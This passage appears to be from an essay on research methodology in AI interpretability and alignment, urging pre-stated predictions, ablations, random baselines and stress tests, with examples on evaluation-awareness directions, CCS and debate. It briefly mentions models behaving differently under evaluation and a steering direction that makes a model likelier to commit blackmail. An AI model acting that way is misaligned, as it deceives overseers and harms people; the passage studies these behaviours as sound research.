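It would help most if researchers stated a theory's distinctive prediction before testing it, including the task, the baseline the method should beat, the rough margin, and the chance that they are wrong. For example, Nanda and colleagues say that in 2024 they would certainly have predicted that SAEs would help suppress evaluation awareness. But they are saying this in hindsight, and other SAE researchers can reasonably say that they never expected it.

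A prediction also has to distinguish the theory from its rivals. High accuracy on yes-no questions was a poor test of whether consistency identifies truth, because contrast pairs alone could produce that accuracy. Google DeepMind recommends predictions about behaviour over claims that make sense only within interpretability. For example, a direction built from evaluation prompts that makes a model more likely to commit blackmail is better evidence than a latent whose label mentions evaluations.

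Researchers should also remove each part of a method in turn. Schouten and Bloem did this with the two terms of the CCS loss, and Choi and colleagues did it by taking a vote before any debate.

Random baselines are just as important when researchers choose the best of many results. Heidari and colleagues took the strongest correlation, across all layers, between their evaluation-awareness direction and what models wrote. For one Qwen model it was 0.188, but random directions reached 0.134 in the same model, so 0.188 is weaker evidence of a link than it would seem alone. In four of the six models, random directions did better than the real one.

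Researchers should test a method where its principle ought to matter most, even if they have to create those conditions. For example, if a method is meant for models that are too advanced for people to judge, Google DeepMind suggests hiding a current model's outputs from the researchers and showing them only to a weaker model. Failure stories like Christiano's are a good source of such tests, and Farquhar and colleagues' "Banana" experiment checked one of these stories with little effort.
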